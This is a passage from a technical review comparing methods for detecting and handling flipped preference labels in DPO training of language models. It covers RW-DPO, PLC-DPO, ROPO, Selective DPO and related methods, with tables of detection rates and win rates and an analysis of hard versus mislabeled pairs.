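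With c = 1 and w_sat = 0.3, the same pair's weight falls from 0.67 to 0.56, 0.50, 0.44, 0.37 and then 0.24. The last weight is below w_sat, so the seventh pass reverses the label completely. The table shows where weights end up at other margins. Its third column compares the pair's gradient with its gradient under DPO when the unstandardized margin is close to zero, where the ratio is 2w − 1.

| Standardized margin z | Final weight, language-model settings | Pull relative to DPO | Final weight, c = 1, w_sat = 0.3 |
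|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| −1 | 0.90 | 80% | 1 |
| −1.5 | 0.72 | 43% | 0.71 |
| −2 | 0.64 | 27% | 0 |
| −3 | 0.57 | 15% | 0 |

A pair with w = ½ has no effect, so a weight of 0.57 comes close to discarding the pair. With the language-model settings, no weight can fall below 0.54, so RW-DPO never reversed a label in that experiment.

### What the consistency theorem covers

Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO can find flipped labels even when a fixed share of the data is flipped, a case R3M's theory does not cover. As the number of pairs grows, the method learns the correct relative importance of the features that make an answer better, and the shares of flipped labels it misses and of correct labels it flags both approach zero. The flips can depend on the features, as long as the initial DPO fit gets their relative importance nearly right.

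The proof is for a linear model, in which each margin is a weighted sum of a fixed number of features, and it assumes that every label is either fully reliable or fully reversed. It also requires true reward gaps to grow faster than log n as the dataset size n grows. Annotators would have to become more decisive as the dataset grew, until close pairs made up a vanishing share of it. Collecting more labels does not have this effect, so the result describes an idealised limit. It is consistent with the information limit on detecting flips from one label per pair, because the growing gaps remove the close pairs on which detection is impossible.

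The main theorems also require the cut c to shrink towards zero, and none of the reported experiments satisfies the resulting condition. An extension covers fixed cuts if the settings allow complete reversal and each weight update runs until it settles. It covers c = 1 with w_sat = 0.3, but not the language-model settings, because flagged pairs keep weights above one half there. The proof also does not show that repeating the procedure improves the fit, since its error bound grows at least 3.4-fold with each pass.

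### Detection in simulation and in a language model

The simulations match the linear model and let Luo and colleagues check every flag. In one design, they flipped 5% or 10% of the labels, all on comparisons with a true reward gap of at least 3.5. In another, they flipped between 10% and 40% at random. They tuned every method on clean validation labels. Relative error is the distance between the estimated and true feature weights, divided by the size of the true weights.

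| Method | Detection, clear-cut flips | Swamping | Precision | Error, random flips | Error, no flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (DPO) | – | – | – | 0.632 | 0.162 |
| Copas loss, one flip rate for all | – | – | – | 0.385 | 0.311 |
| Dropping the highest losses | 94% | 0.4% | 95% | 0.410 | 0.722 |
| R3M-style correction terms | 99% | 35% | 19% | 0.393 | 0.466 |
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15% | 35% | 0.394 | 0.250 |
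| RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 91% | 0.381 | 0.178 |

RW-DPO finds nearly all the clear-cut flips and flags few correct labels, but dropping the pairs with the highest losses, the idea behind ROPO's filter, detects flips just as well. RW-DPO improves on dropping mainly when there are no flips, because it can leave every weight at 1. Under random flips, it barely improves on the Copas loss, which assumes the same flip rate for every pair and is RE-PO's loss with a single annotator and a fixed s. Separate weights for each pair therefore add little there to a well-chosen common flip rate.

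Even with clear-cut flips, tuning on the validation data mostly selected settings that lower weights without reversing labels. Luo and colleagues explain that reversing a few correct comparisons worsens the fit more than reversing a flipped one improves it. With settings that allow reversal, RW-DPO reversed 56% of the flips at a gap of 3.5 or more, and 85% at a gap of 4.5 or more, with a precision of about 99%.

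Detection is far weaker in a language model. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for two epochs on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels flipped at random. RW-DPO flagged 30% to 31% of the flipped pairs and 11% to 13% of the others. Its precision was 24%, 40% and 50% at the three flip rates. These figures are not directly comparable with the 95% and 91% from the simulation, where all the flips were on clear-cut comparisons, because random flips also fall on close pairs, where no method can identify them reliably. The true precision is probably somewhat higher, because errors already in UltraFeedback were counted as correct labels.

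The table uses the published rates to calculate how each way of handling flagged pairs would change the noise rate. The first two columns of counts are per 1,000 pairs. The "lower weights" column uses RW-DPO's actual weights and counts each pair in proportion to its influence on training when the margin is near zero.

| Flip rate | Flipped pairs flagged | Correct pairs flagged | Noise rate after lower weights | After discarding | After reversing |
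|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31 | 97 | 9% | 8% | 17% |
| 20% | 61 | 91 | 18% | 16% | 23% |
| 30% | 89 | 90 | 28% | 26% | 30% |

Reversing the flagged labels would make the data worse at the two lower flip rates and leave it unchanged at 30%. By the same calculation, reversing them improves the data in the simulation with clear-cut flips. If 75 labels in 1,000 are flipped, reversing the flagged labels cuts the noise rate from 7.5% to 1.1%, while discarding them cuts it to 0.4% but removes 78 comparisons.

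Lower weights are therefore the cautious choice for the language model, but they reduce the effective noise rate only from 20% to about 18%, which is too small a change to explain a large improvement in the model's answers.

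## How the methods compare in head-to-head tests

Several of these methods show large gains in their developers' own tests, but the gains often change when someone else reruns the method. In the table, "points above DPO" means that both models' answers were compared with the same baseline answers. A "win rate against DPO" compares the two models' answers directly, so 50% means no difference.

| Method | Developers' own result | Result in a later rerun |
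|---|---|---|
| ROPO | 0.5 to 22 points above DPO with published labels | 59.6% against DPO on UltraFeedback, 34.6% on Nectar-60k |
| Dr. DPO | 2.3 points above DPO with published labels, 12.7 points with 40% flips | 50.3% against DPO, averaged over 57 tests |
| PLC-DPO | 60.5% against DPO, averaged over the same 57 tests | about 54% against DPO trained on unflipped labels, at flip rates from 0% to 30% |

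### The 57-test comparison

The 57 tests come from *PLC-DPO*. Its developers trained language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for one epoch with DPO and six other methods, including γ-PO, which gives each pair its own target margin. The training data were UltraFeedback, HH-Golden (HH-RLHF prompts with better preferred answers), Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k. The developers describe the last two as comparatively clean. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 then compared each model's answers to up to seven sets of test prompts with those of a DPO model trained on the same data.

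| Method | UltraFeedback (21 tests) | HH-Golden (15) | Nectar-60k (14) | ORPO-mix-40k (7) | All 57 | Worst test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.7% | 74.3% | 50.6% | 50.2% | 60.5% | 41.2% |
| rDPO | 45.4% | 78.9% | 49.2% | 48.1% | 55.5% | 36.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 50.2% | 52.7% | 48.5% | 49.2% | 50.3% | 37.6% |
| γ-PO | 49.6% | 51.2% | 48.7% | 48.9% | 49.7% | 42.5% |
| RE-PO | 48.0% | 50.4% | 49.9% | 48.8% | 49.2% | 36.5% |
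| ROPO | 59.6% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 48.9% | 46.7% | 12.7% |

PLC-DPO has the best average, but its gains come from two of the four datasets. On Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, no method beats DPO by one point or more. The 57 results are also not fully independent, because they come from only ten training runs per method, each tested on several sets of prompts.

rDPO owes its second place to HH-Golden. Without that dataset it would average 47.1%, against 55.6% for PLC-DPO. It is also unclear which method the row represents. The list of baselines credits "rDPO" to a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues, whose method penalises long answers, and not to Chowdhury and colleagues. If the developers ran the length penalty, the row has no bearing on noise correction.

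The near-50% results for Dr. DPO and RE-PO may partly reflect the shared settings. The runs used β = 0.01, so the log-probability ratio between two answers has to change by 100 to change the margin by 1. If most margins stay between −0.3 and 0.3, DPO gives a pair at the bottom of that range only 1.35 times the weight of a pair at the top. Few labels then contradict the model strongly, so a loss that down-weights strong contradictions has little effect. PLC-DPO avoids this problem by standardizing the margins.

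### Where ROPO collapsed

ROPO nearly matches PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback, one of the datasets Liang and colleagues used to develop it. Most of its sharp drop on Nectar-60k and HH-Golden comes from one language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 26.0% after training on Nectar-60k and 31.2% after training on HH-Golden. The Nectar-trained version had the lowest score, 12.7%, on HH-RLHF prompts. After training on the same two datasets, Llama-3-8B averaged 48.3% and 42.7%, and Mistral-7B averaged 36.3% and 48.9%.

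PLC-DPO's developers did not tune ROPO for these datasets. They took its settings from the original paper and code and used the same ones throughout. They also kept PLC-DPO's settings fixed, but had compared three presets for it. PLC-DPO does not seem to need careful tuning, at least on UltraFeedback, where 24 variations of its constants gave average win rates between 52.9% and 64.4% against DPO.

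The comparison therefore shows that ROPO can fail badly on new data with its default settings, but not that a tuned version would fail. Losing correct pairs seems too mild a problem to produce a 12.7% win rate by itself, and ROPO's replacement pairs could do more damage. However, the description of the baselines does not make clear whether the one-epoch runs included ROPO's filter and replacements.

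With added flips, ROPO's results on Nectar-60k look completely different. The next table gives averages over three sets of test prompts for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Nectar-60k, 0% flipped | 20% | 30% | ORPO-mix-40k, 0% flipped | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 46.2% | 51.8% | 54.3% | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.9% |
| ROPO | 25.9% | 56.5% | 69.3% | 50.3% | 62.0% | 68.7% |
| PLC-DPO | 50.0% | 56.5% | 72.3% | 50.9% | 60.5% | 69.5% |

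ROPO and PLC-DPO are each compared with DPO trained on the same flipped labels, and DPO gets worse as the flip rate rises. Their win rates increase because the flips harm them less than they harm DPO. On this measure, the two methods are about equally resistant to random flips.

### Injected flips against a fixed opponent

In a second test, the same developers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback with up to 30% of the labels flipped. They compared each resulting model with the same baseline, a model trained with DPO on the unflipped data, using the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark as prompts.

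| Method | 0% flipped | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 54.4% | 49.4% | 46.9% | 35.0% | 26.9% |
| γ-PO | 52.5% | 51.9% | 48.8% | 43.8% | 31.3% |
| Dr. DPO | 53.1% | 51.3% | 46.3% | 43.1% | 33.8% |
| RE-PO | 61.3% | 46.9% | 48.1% | 40.6% | 38.8% |
| ROPO | 58.8% | 55.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 66.9% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 61.9% |

With 80 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 5.6 points. Chance could therefore explain odd results such as ROPO and PLC-DPO both improving when flips rise from 10% to 20%. It could also explain PLC-DPO's five-point lead over ROPO at 30%, but both methods lead the other four by more than chance would explain.

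Testing on Vicuna favours PLC-DPO. With the same language model and no added label flips, PLC-DPO won 52.5% of comparisons on 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts but only 42.5% on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations.

### The rerun by Luo and colleagues

Luo and colleagues reran PLC-DPO alongside their own RW-DPO, using PLC-DPO's public code and the same small Qwen model and judge. They repeated every run with three seeds on part of UltraFeedback and tested on 2,000 prompts. Every row compares a method with DPO trained for two epochs on unflipped labels. rDPO is the noise correction by Chowdhury and colleagues, and both rDPO and cDPO received the true flip rate.

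| Method | Epochs | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2 | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | 2 | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | 2 | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 2 | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 2 | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 1 | 37.8% | 33.6% | 30.1% | 26.4% |
| PLC-DPO | 1 | 48.5% | 44.8% | 40.2% | 32.6% |
| RW-DPO | 1 | 48.8% | 46.2% | 40.1% | 31.6% |

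After two epochs of training, DPO's performance falls steadily as more labels are flipped, while PLC-DPO and RW-DPO stay near 54%. The drop is smaller with rDPO and larger with cDPO. This is the best evidence that a method that isn't given the noise rate can outperform one that is.

However, this resistance depends on the amount of training. After one epoch, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO fall by 12 and 15 points as the share of flipped labels rises from 10% to 30%, while DPO falls by only 7. Luo and colleagues explain that reweighting works only once the policy's margins are sharp enough. Their one-epoch results describe an early stage of training, since two epochs on their subset take 621 steps, while one epoch on the full dataset in the PLC-DPO experiments takes roughly 1,000.

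### Correcting labels or changing the training

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO could keep performing well because they correct flipped labels. They could also help for a reason unrelated to label errors, such as regularization, which keeps the model from fitting individual labels too closely.

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO extend their lead over DPO as label noise increases, which suggests that they work by correcting for the noise. After two epochs, PLC-DPO leads DPO by 3.8 points without added flips and by 19.5 points with 30% added flips. But the measured corrections are too small or too poorly targeted to explain this growth. RW-DPO's weights barely reduce the effective noise rate, and PLC-DPO's final weights do not single out flipped pairs.

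Accuracy on unflipped held-out labels is also evidence against label correction as the main effect, since recovering the original labels should have raised it. With 30% of labels flipped, the second epoch raised PLC-DPO's win rate from 32.6% to 54.0% but lowered its accuracy from 64.1% to 61.0%. After two epochs, RW-DPO's accuracy was 61.2%, DPO's 65.3% and cDPO's 66.9%, so the methods with the best win rates agreed least often with the correct labels.

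PLC-DPO also beat DPO on HH-Golden, winning 74.3% of comparisons, even though few labels there should be wrong because the preferred answers were deliberately made better than the original ones.

Ordinary regularization also does not explain these results well. cDPO, which smooths every label by the same amount, has the lowest win rates. Without added label flips, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO nearly match the two-epoch DPO model's quality after one epoch, so they seem to speed up training more than they restrain it.

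More likely, both methods give less weight to any pair that contradicts what the model has already learned, whether or not its label is wrong. The model then learns the patterns that most pairs share more strongly and the exceptions less well. A judge that favors those patterns will prefer the model's answers, even though the model ranks some pairs less accurately. Assigning the same weights to pairs at random would test this explanation, because the benefit should disappear if it depends on which pairs get less weight.

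### How far to trust the win rates

Most of these results come from the inventors of one of the methods tested, who know how to set up their own method and have less reason to make the others perform well. Luo and colleagues' rerun is a partial exception, since PLC-DPO did as well as their own method. But they kept the evaluation code and judge used by PLC-DPO's developers, so any flaw in those would affect both the original results and the rerun.

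Most of the 57 tests also use a single training run, and results can vary considerably with the random seed. PLC-DPO's developers trained DPO with three seeds and compared all three models with the first. The average win rate was 46.9% on UltraFeedback prompts and 41.3% on Vicuna. Since the first model scores 50% against itself, the other two must have averaged about 45% and 37%. Changing only the seed can therefore shift a result by 5 points even on 2,000 prompts, as much as many of the differences between methods. Over three seeds, ROPO led PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback by 55.8% to 54.8%, while PLC-DPO led on Vicuna by 66.3% to 58.5%.

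The judge matters as well. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial language model, compared the same Qwen2.5-7B answers on Vicuna:

| Method | Win rate against DPO, Skywork as judge | Win rate against DPO, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ROPO | 71.9% | 55.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 76.9% | 61.3% |

The order is the same, but the gains are much smaller. With Claude as the judge on 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, PLC-DPO scored 56.75% and ROPO scored 56.5%, a difference of half a comparison.

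All the models in these comparisons have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The PLC-DPO experiments and those of Luo and colleagues also involved training only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, instead of the whole model. Full training gives a model more capacity to memorise flipped labels, so the results are weak evidence about large commercial systems.

### Errors that are not random

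Tests with random flips don't show how a method handles biases that many labels share. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) tested one such bias by flipping pairs in HH-RLHF according to answer length, so that the labels favoured shorter answers. Dr. DPO had resisted random flips in Wu and colleagues' experiments with the same dataset and language model, Pythia-2.8B. Under the length-dependent flips, its accuracy dropped below plain DPO's once the flip rate reached 20%, which is consistent with confirmation bias.

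The performance of Cho and colleagues' own method, GAPO, declined more gradually and stayed above that of the others. GAPO shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces a batch's average margin, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall furthest. However, with 20% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped at random, it barely beat Dr. DPO, with length-adjusted win rates of 27.8% and 27.4% for Mistral-7B.

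Luo and colleagues simulated annotators whose mistakes depended on a feature unrelated to quality, and measured the angle between the learned and true directions of preference, where zero is perfect. With 10% of labels flipped, the angle was 16° for DPO and 14° for RW-DPO, and with 40% flipped it was 58° to 60° for every method. RW-DPO hardly corrected the bias, even with the advantage of tuning on clean labels.

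Some tests use the published labels, with whatever errors the annotators made. PLC-DPO's developers trained Qwen2.5-7B on the original HH-RLHF. Against DPO, PLC-DPO won 56.5% of comparisons, ROPO won 53.1% and RE-PO won 46.7%. But the answers in this older dataset were worse than those the model could already write. Every method eventually made the model worse, so some of PLC-DPO's advantage is that it did so more slowly.

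Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning data on four datasets without artificially flipping any labels. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its answers with a separate reward model. One method, similar to small-loss selection, averages the margins of eight reward models trained on the dataset and drops the pairs with the lowest averages. Dropping between 10% and 40% of pairs this way raised the average score in only 6 of 16 cases, and on UltraFeedback it lowered the score every time.

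A better method removed pairs whose labels disagreed with a majority of six publicly available reward models, and it raised the score on all four datasets. These models were trained on other data, so they could catch errors that a model trained on the same labels would repeat. They may also favor the same responses as the scoring model, which would exaggerate the gain. Yeh and Li tested five approaches both by removing suspect pairs and by reversing their labels, and removal scored higher in 16 of 20 comparisons. Many of the suspect pairs they read had vague or empty prompts, which reversing the label cannot fix.

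## Hard pairs with correct labels

Removing a pair does little harm when its label is wrong or its prompt is empty. But a model can also rank the responses in a correctly labeled pair in the wrong order because the pair is hard for it. The table compares four kinds of hard pair with a pair whose label is flipped.

| Pair | Example | Why the model contradicts the label |
|---|---|---|
| Close in quality | two good summaries, one slightly more complete | the difference is too small for the model to detect |
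| Beyond the model's ability | two answers to a sum with 15-digit numbers | the model cannot add the numbers and goes by style |
| Rare topic | two answers about repairing a church organ | few other pairs teach what matters here |
| Against a habit | a short right answer and a long wrong one | most other pairs have taught the model to favour length |
| Flipped label | a clear answer and an evasive one, with the evasive one marked as preferred | the model is right and the label is wrong |

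If all five pairs have the same margin, they have the same loss and gradient weight, so no method that uses only the current margin can treat them differently.

The best treatment still depends on why a pair is hard. Discarding a close pair does little harm because either answer would have been acceptable, and so does discarding a pair whose judgement the model cannot follow, because the model could at most memorise the label. But a pair on a rare topic may be the only example of it, and a pair that contradicts a model's bad habit is valuable because few others correct that habit.

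### The case for dropping hard pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that training on pairs beyond a model's capacity makes the model worse even when the labels are right. They measure a pair's difficulty by its validation loss. They split a dataset at random into two halves, train a model with DPO on each half, and compute each pair's loss under the model that did not train on it, so a low loss cannot come from memorising the label. They do this for three random splits, training six models in total, and average the three losses for each pair.

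They then trained four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on a smaller dataset, Argilla-dpo-mix-7k. When the pairs were sorted from easy to difficult, win rates fell once training reached the difficult pairs. Models trained only on the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback, or the easiest 60% of the smaller dataset, did about equally well whether the pairs were sorted or shuffled. The gain therefore comes mainly from leaving out the difficult pairs rather than from sorting. In further tests with Mistral-7B, neither changing the learning rate nor mixing random pairs into each batch prevented the decline.

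Their method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest part of the data, here half of UltraFeedback. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, win rates on Arena-Hard (a second set of prompts), and accuracy on GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems). WPO is a DPO variant that gives more weight to pairs whose answers the current model is likely to write.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B | Arena-Hard, Mistral | Arena-Hard, Llama | GSM8K, Mistral | GSM8K, Llama |
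|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 18.2% | 10.4% | 15.9% | 30.4% | 54.8% |
| DPO, suspect labels reversed | 15.4% | 19.1% | 10.9% | 16.2% | – | – |
| WPO | 24.4% | 23.1% | 16.7% | 23.1% | 32.1% | 44.6% |
| Selective DPO | 27.1% | 24.9% | 17.0% | 24.1% | 14.5% | 48.8% |

On AlpacaEval 2, Selective DPO beats DPO by 12 points with Mistral and 7 with Llama after adjusting for length. Without the adjustment, the leads are 16 and 10 points, so longer answers account for some of the gain. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the tendency toward longer answers. They also chose 50% after seeing results on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, so the gains on Arena-Hard are better evidence. WPO comes within 3 points of Selective DPO on both benchmarks without discarding any pairs.

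Yeh and Li's results on UltraFeedback suggest the opposite, since dropping the lowest-margin pairs always lowered the score. One possible reason is that their reward models had trained on the same dataset, whereas Gao and colleagues score only held-out pairs.

Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, discard far fewer pairs. Their method, RAPPO, filters each training batch in three steps:

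1. Compute the ratio π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x), which compares the probabilities that the reference model gives to the preferred and rejected answers.
2. Keep every pair whose ratio is above a threshold τ.
3. Rank the other pairs by loss, discard the q pairs with the highest loss, and train on the rest.

In a test on controlled text generation, DPO reached a reward of 1.55, and 6.3% of its outputs were toxic. Discarding one pair from each batch of 32, with τ = 1, raised the reward to 1.66 and reduced toxicity to 2.6%. Discarding four gave 1.68 and 2.3%, but with eight the reward fell to 1.64. Most of the improvement thus came from removing about 3% of the data, which suggests that a few pairs were very harmful rather than that many were beyond the model's capacity.

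On PKU-SafeRLHF, RAPPO scored 35% higher than DPO on helpfulness and 21% lower on harmlessness. Zhu and colleagues count both as gains, which makes sense only if a lower harmlessness score means safer answers.

Longer answers have lower probabilities because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of one half on average, an answer of 110 tokens is about a thousand times less likely than one of 100. Unless the code corrects for length, RAPPO will therefore mostly discard pairs whose preferred answer is the longer one. A useful side effect is that it will keep most pairs in which a short right answer is preferred to a long wrong one.

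Zhu and colleagues also claim that, to first order, the pairs this rule chooses lower the expected loss in one training step at least as much as any other choice would, and that the gap between performance on training data and on new data has a tighter bound than under DPO. They list minimal variance as a third theoretical advantage, but the inequality printed under that heading gives RAPPO the largest variance, probably by mistake.

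The bound on the gap relies on uniform stability, which means that replacing one training pair changes the trained model's loss only slightly. Removing the most extreme pairs can improve stability whether their labels are right or wrong, so the theorem does not distinguish hard pairs from flipped ones. The filter does not distinguish them either, because pairs with flipped labels also tend to have a low ratio and a high loss.

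### Whether the dropped pairs had wrong labels

Gao and colleagues try to rule out wrong labels as the cause of the decline in performance. In one test, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, and the decline remained. They conclude that label noise is not the primary cause.

However, this test can detect wrong labels only if they make up more than half of the hardest pairs. If 150 labels in 1,000 are wrong and 120 of these are among the hardest 400 pairs, reversing all 400 labels leaves 280 of them wrong, so performance should get worse. Dropping the 400 pairs instead leaves 30 wrong labels among 600, which cuts the noise rate from 15% to 5%. Wrong labels could therefore explain both why dropping the pairs helps and why reversing their labels doesn't.

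In a more selective test on UltraFeedback, they reversed only the labels that disagreed with a separate reward model, ArmoRM. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rates by less than one point (see the table above). The result is better evidence that correcting labels adds little, but the test compares reversing one set of pairs with dropping another. Dropping the reversed pairs instead would have been a more direct control, particularly because Yeh and Li found that removal usually works better than reversal.

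Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on pairs sorted from easy to difficult and estimated the share of the data at which each performed best. This was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. Larger models can evidently use pairs that harm smaller ones, as one would expect if those pairs are difficult but correctly labeled.

Wrong labels could produce the same trend, though. If 15% of labels are wrong and a large model ranks pairs well, nearly all the wrong labels will fall in the last 19% of its ranking. A smaller model ranks less accurately and may spread them over the last 36%, so its performance starts to fall earlier. Training the large model on the small model's ranking would help separate the two explanations. Gao and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model and the ranking from a 3-billion one, but the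 results were slightly worse than with the larger model's own ranking, which fits either explanation.

Their own reading of the data suggests that both kinds of pair are present. Near the point where the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's performance begins to decline, they show three correctly labeled pairs whose prompts require skill, including a long addition and a translation from Japanese into Filipino. They judge two of the three pairs with the highest loss to be mislabeled. In one of these, the prompt asks a question with fixed options, and an excited, rambling reply is labeled as better than a plain "Yes." Six pairs are too few for an estimate, but they suggest that wrong labels become more common towards the end of the ranking.

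### The case for keeping hard pairs

Dropping hard pairs can lower accuracy on math problems. On GSM8K, Selective DPO scored below DPO with all four models. With Mistral, it solved 14.5% of the problems, compared with 30.4% for DPO, and with the other three models it scored between 1 and 6 points lower. Gao and colleagues give two reasons for the Mistral result. The filter often removes mathematical pairs because they are difficult, and the trained model often wrote correct answers in a conversational form that the scoring program did not accept. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised Mistral's accuracy to 28.6%.

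Vitaly Feldman's long-tail argument, from 2020, is the best-known general case for learning from unusual examples. In many datasets, a large share of the examples belong to kinds that appear only once or twice. A single example of a rare kind looks much like an error, but it is the only information the dataset contains about that kind. A training method that ignores such examples is therefore less accurate on later examples of the same kinds.

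Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs in a dataset concern topics that appear only once, and these topics make up a tenth of users' prompts. If 20% of the labels are flipped and the other pairs provide no information about these topics, learning from the rare pairs gives the right preference on 80% of the rare topics. Discarding them leaves the model at chance, or 50%. Keeping them is worthwhile as long as fewer than half of their labels are wrong. Discarding should do less harm in real preference data, because accuracy and clarity matter on most topics, and a model can partly judge responses on a rare topic by what it has learned from others.

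*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs with small margins, arguing that they provide the strongest learning signal. Among pairs whose margin is not negative, those with a margin near zero have the largest weight in DPO's gradient. This argument depends on the labels being right, since DPO gives even larger weights to flipped pairs with negative margins.

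Selective DPO does nearly the opposite. If a model agrees with 70% of held-out labels, the easiest half of the pairs all have clearly positive margins, so the filter discards the pairs with margins near zero. "Difficult" therefore covers both pairs on which the model is undecided and pairs on which it confidently disagrees with the label, and results for one group are weak evidence about the other.

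Reward-model experiments suggest judging a pair by its effect on the model rather than its difficulty. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) train a reward model, calculate how slightly changing each training pair's weight would affect the loss on a small set of trusted comparisons, adjust the weights to reduce that loss, and repeat. A hard pair with a correct label can then gain weight if learning from it improves predictions on the trusted comparisons.

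They applied this to 155,577 comparisons from Arena, a site where people compare language models, using comparisons from science, mathematics and coding as the trusted set. The loss on held-out comparisons from those fields fell from 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 of random guessing, to 0.557. In a related test, weighting all the pairs gave a loss of 0.578, while the best method that discarded pairs gave 0.619. When they added pairs that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, the learned weights on those pairs fell.

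Driss and colleagues also noticed that methods that kept only a small share of the pairs tended to select long responses. They suggest that the reward models then relied on length and had large losses on pairs where the shorter response was preferred. A filter can thus make some pairs harder by strengthening the reward model's reliance on length.

Weights that Driss and colleagues learned with a half-billion-parameter model also improved reward models of up to 7 billion parameters. This suggests that much of a pair's usefulness does not depend on model size, although weights learned directly on the larger models might have worked better still. The method selects for relevance to a chosen field as well as for label quality, so the results do not show that difficult pairs are the most useful.

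### How a preference for middling difficulty can select noise

*LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment in which a common compromise, avoiding both the easiest and the hardest examples, fails badly. The experiment uses reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones.

In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model generated 64 answers to each of 512 problems. For half of the problems, every reward was replaced with the result of a fair coin flip. Each method then selected 128 problems to train on. A rule that picked the problems with success rates closest to 50% selected 111 corrupted ones, compared with an expected 64 for random choice. Coin flips produce success rates near 50%, so the corrupted problems looked ideally difficult.

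Selecting problems by their gradients did much better. One method chose problems whose training gradients pointed in a similar direction to those of 43 uncorrupted target problems, and it selected 35 corrupted problems. LESSER, a version that needs less compute because it uses only the gradient of the model's output layer, selected 38.

These are not preference pairs, and their corruption differs from a flipped label. The closest equivalent in preference data is a group of pairs with random labels, such as near-ties that annotators clicked through quickly. A model cannot learn to predict those labels, so its held-out margins on them should stay near zero, and a method that selects pairs with small margins would include them. A flipped label on a clear-cut pair usually has a strongly negative margin, so the method would not select that pair.

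Selection by gradients needs trusted examples, as does the method of Driss and colleagues, although a few may be enough. Driss and colleagues got their best results by reserving 250 trusted pairs to set the weights and adding their other trusted pairs to the training data. But if the trusted labels share a bias with the training labels, pairs that contradict the bias will still look harmful.

### Signals that might separate hard from wrong

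Without trusted labels, one can look for other differences between hard and flipped pairs. The table shows what one would expect from four signals.

| Pair | Loss during training | After more training on other pairs | Larger model | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close in quality | stays near 0.69 | drifts | undecided | agrees about half the time |
| Beyond the model's ability | stays high | fades | agrees with the label | agrees, if competent |
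| Rare topic | falls late | persists | often agrees | agrees, if informed |
| Against a habit | rises, then may fall | fades quickly | may share the habit | agrees, unless they share the habit |
| Flipped label | rises | fades quickly | contradicts the label | disagrees |

*Dataset Cartography* (2020) sorts training examples by the average probability that the model gives to the label over the epochs, and by how much this probability varies. Examples with a consistently low probability are called hard to learn, and those with a strongly varying one are called ambiguous. The method was developed for text classification, including deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In one hard-to-learn example, the statement that one woman is driving a blue car is wrongly labeled as following from a description of a group of men driving it. The ambiguous group also contains doubtful labels,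 so the groups do not separate errors cleanly.

*Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps* (2022) reports that models trained mostly on ambiguous examples, with few or no hard-to-learn ones, generally did very well on data from other sources. This supports dropping examples whose labels consistently disagree with the model's predictions and keeping those on which its predictions vary during training.

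Gao and colleagues tried a similar signal on preference pairs, the "learned step", which is the training step after which a held-out pair's margin stays above 0.4. They measured it for 300 pairs in 40 runs with four models, and the pairs were learned in much the same order each time. This shows that difficulty is a stable property of a pair, but a clear-cut pair with a flipped label would also be learned late in every run. The learned step also correlated with the final validation loss at 0.92 to 0.93, so it added little information beyond the loss.

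Forgetting is a more promising signal in theory. One trains a model on half of the data until it has memorised the labels, then continues on the other half. If a label was flipped, the new pairs contradict it and the model should soon forget it. Little in the new data contradicts a pair on a rare topic, so the model should remember it for longer. Maini, Garg and colleagues found this in classification tasks in 2022. Nobody appears to have tested it on preference pairs. The model would probably forget a correct pair that contradicts a general trend in the data as quickly as a flipped one.

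Agreement with a larger model should help most with pairs beyond the smaller model's ability. The shares that Gao and colleagues report for different model sizes imply that at least 48% of the pairs too difficult for the 3-billion-parameter model were usable by the 14-billion-parameter model. If most of those labels are correct, discarding every pair whose label the small model contradicts would lose a lot of good data. However, both models were trained on the same labels, so they may have the same biases. The independent reward models that Yeh and Li used are therefore a better check.

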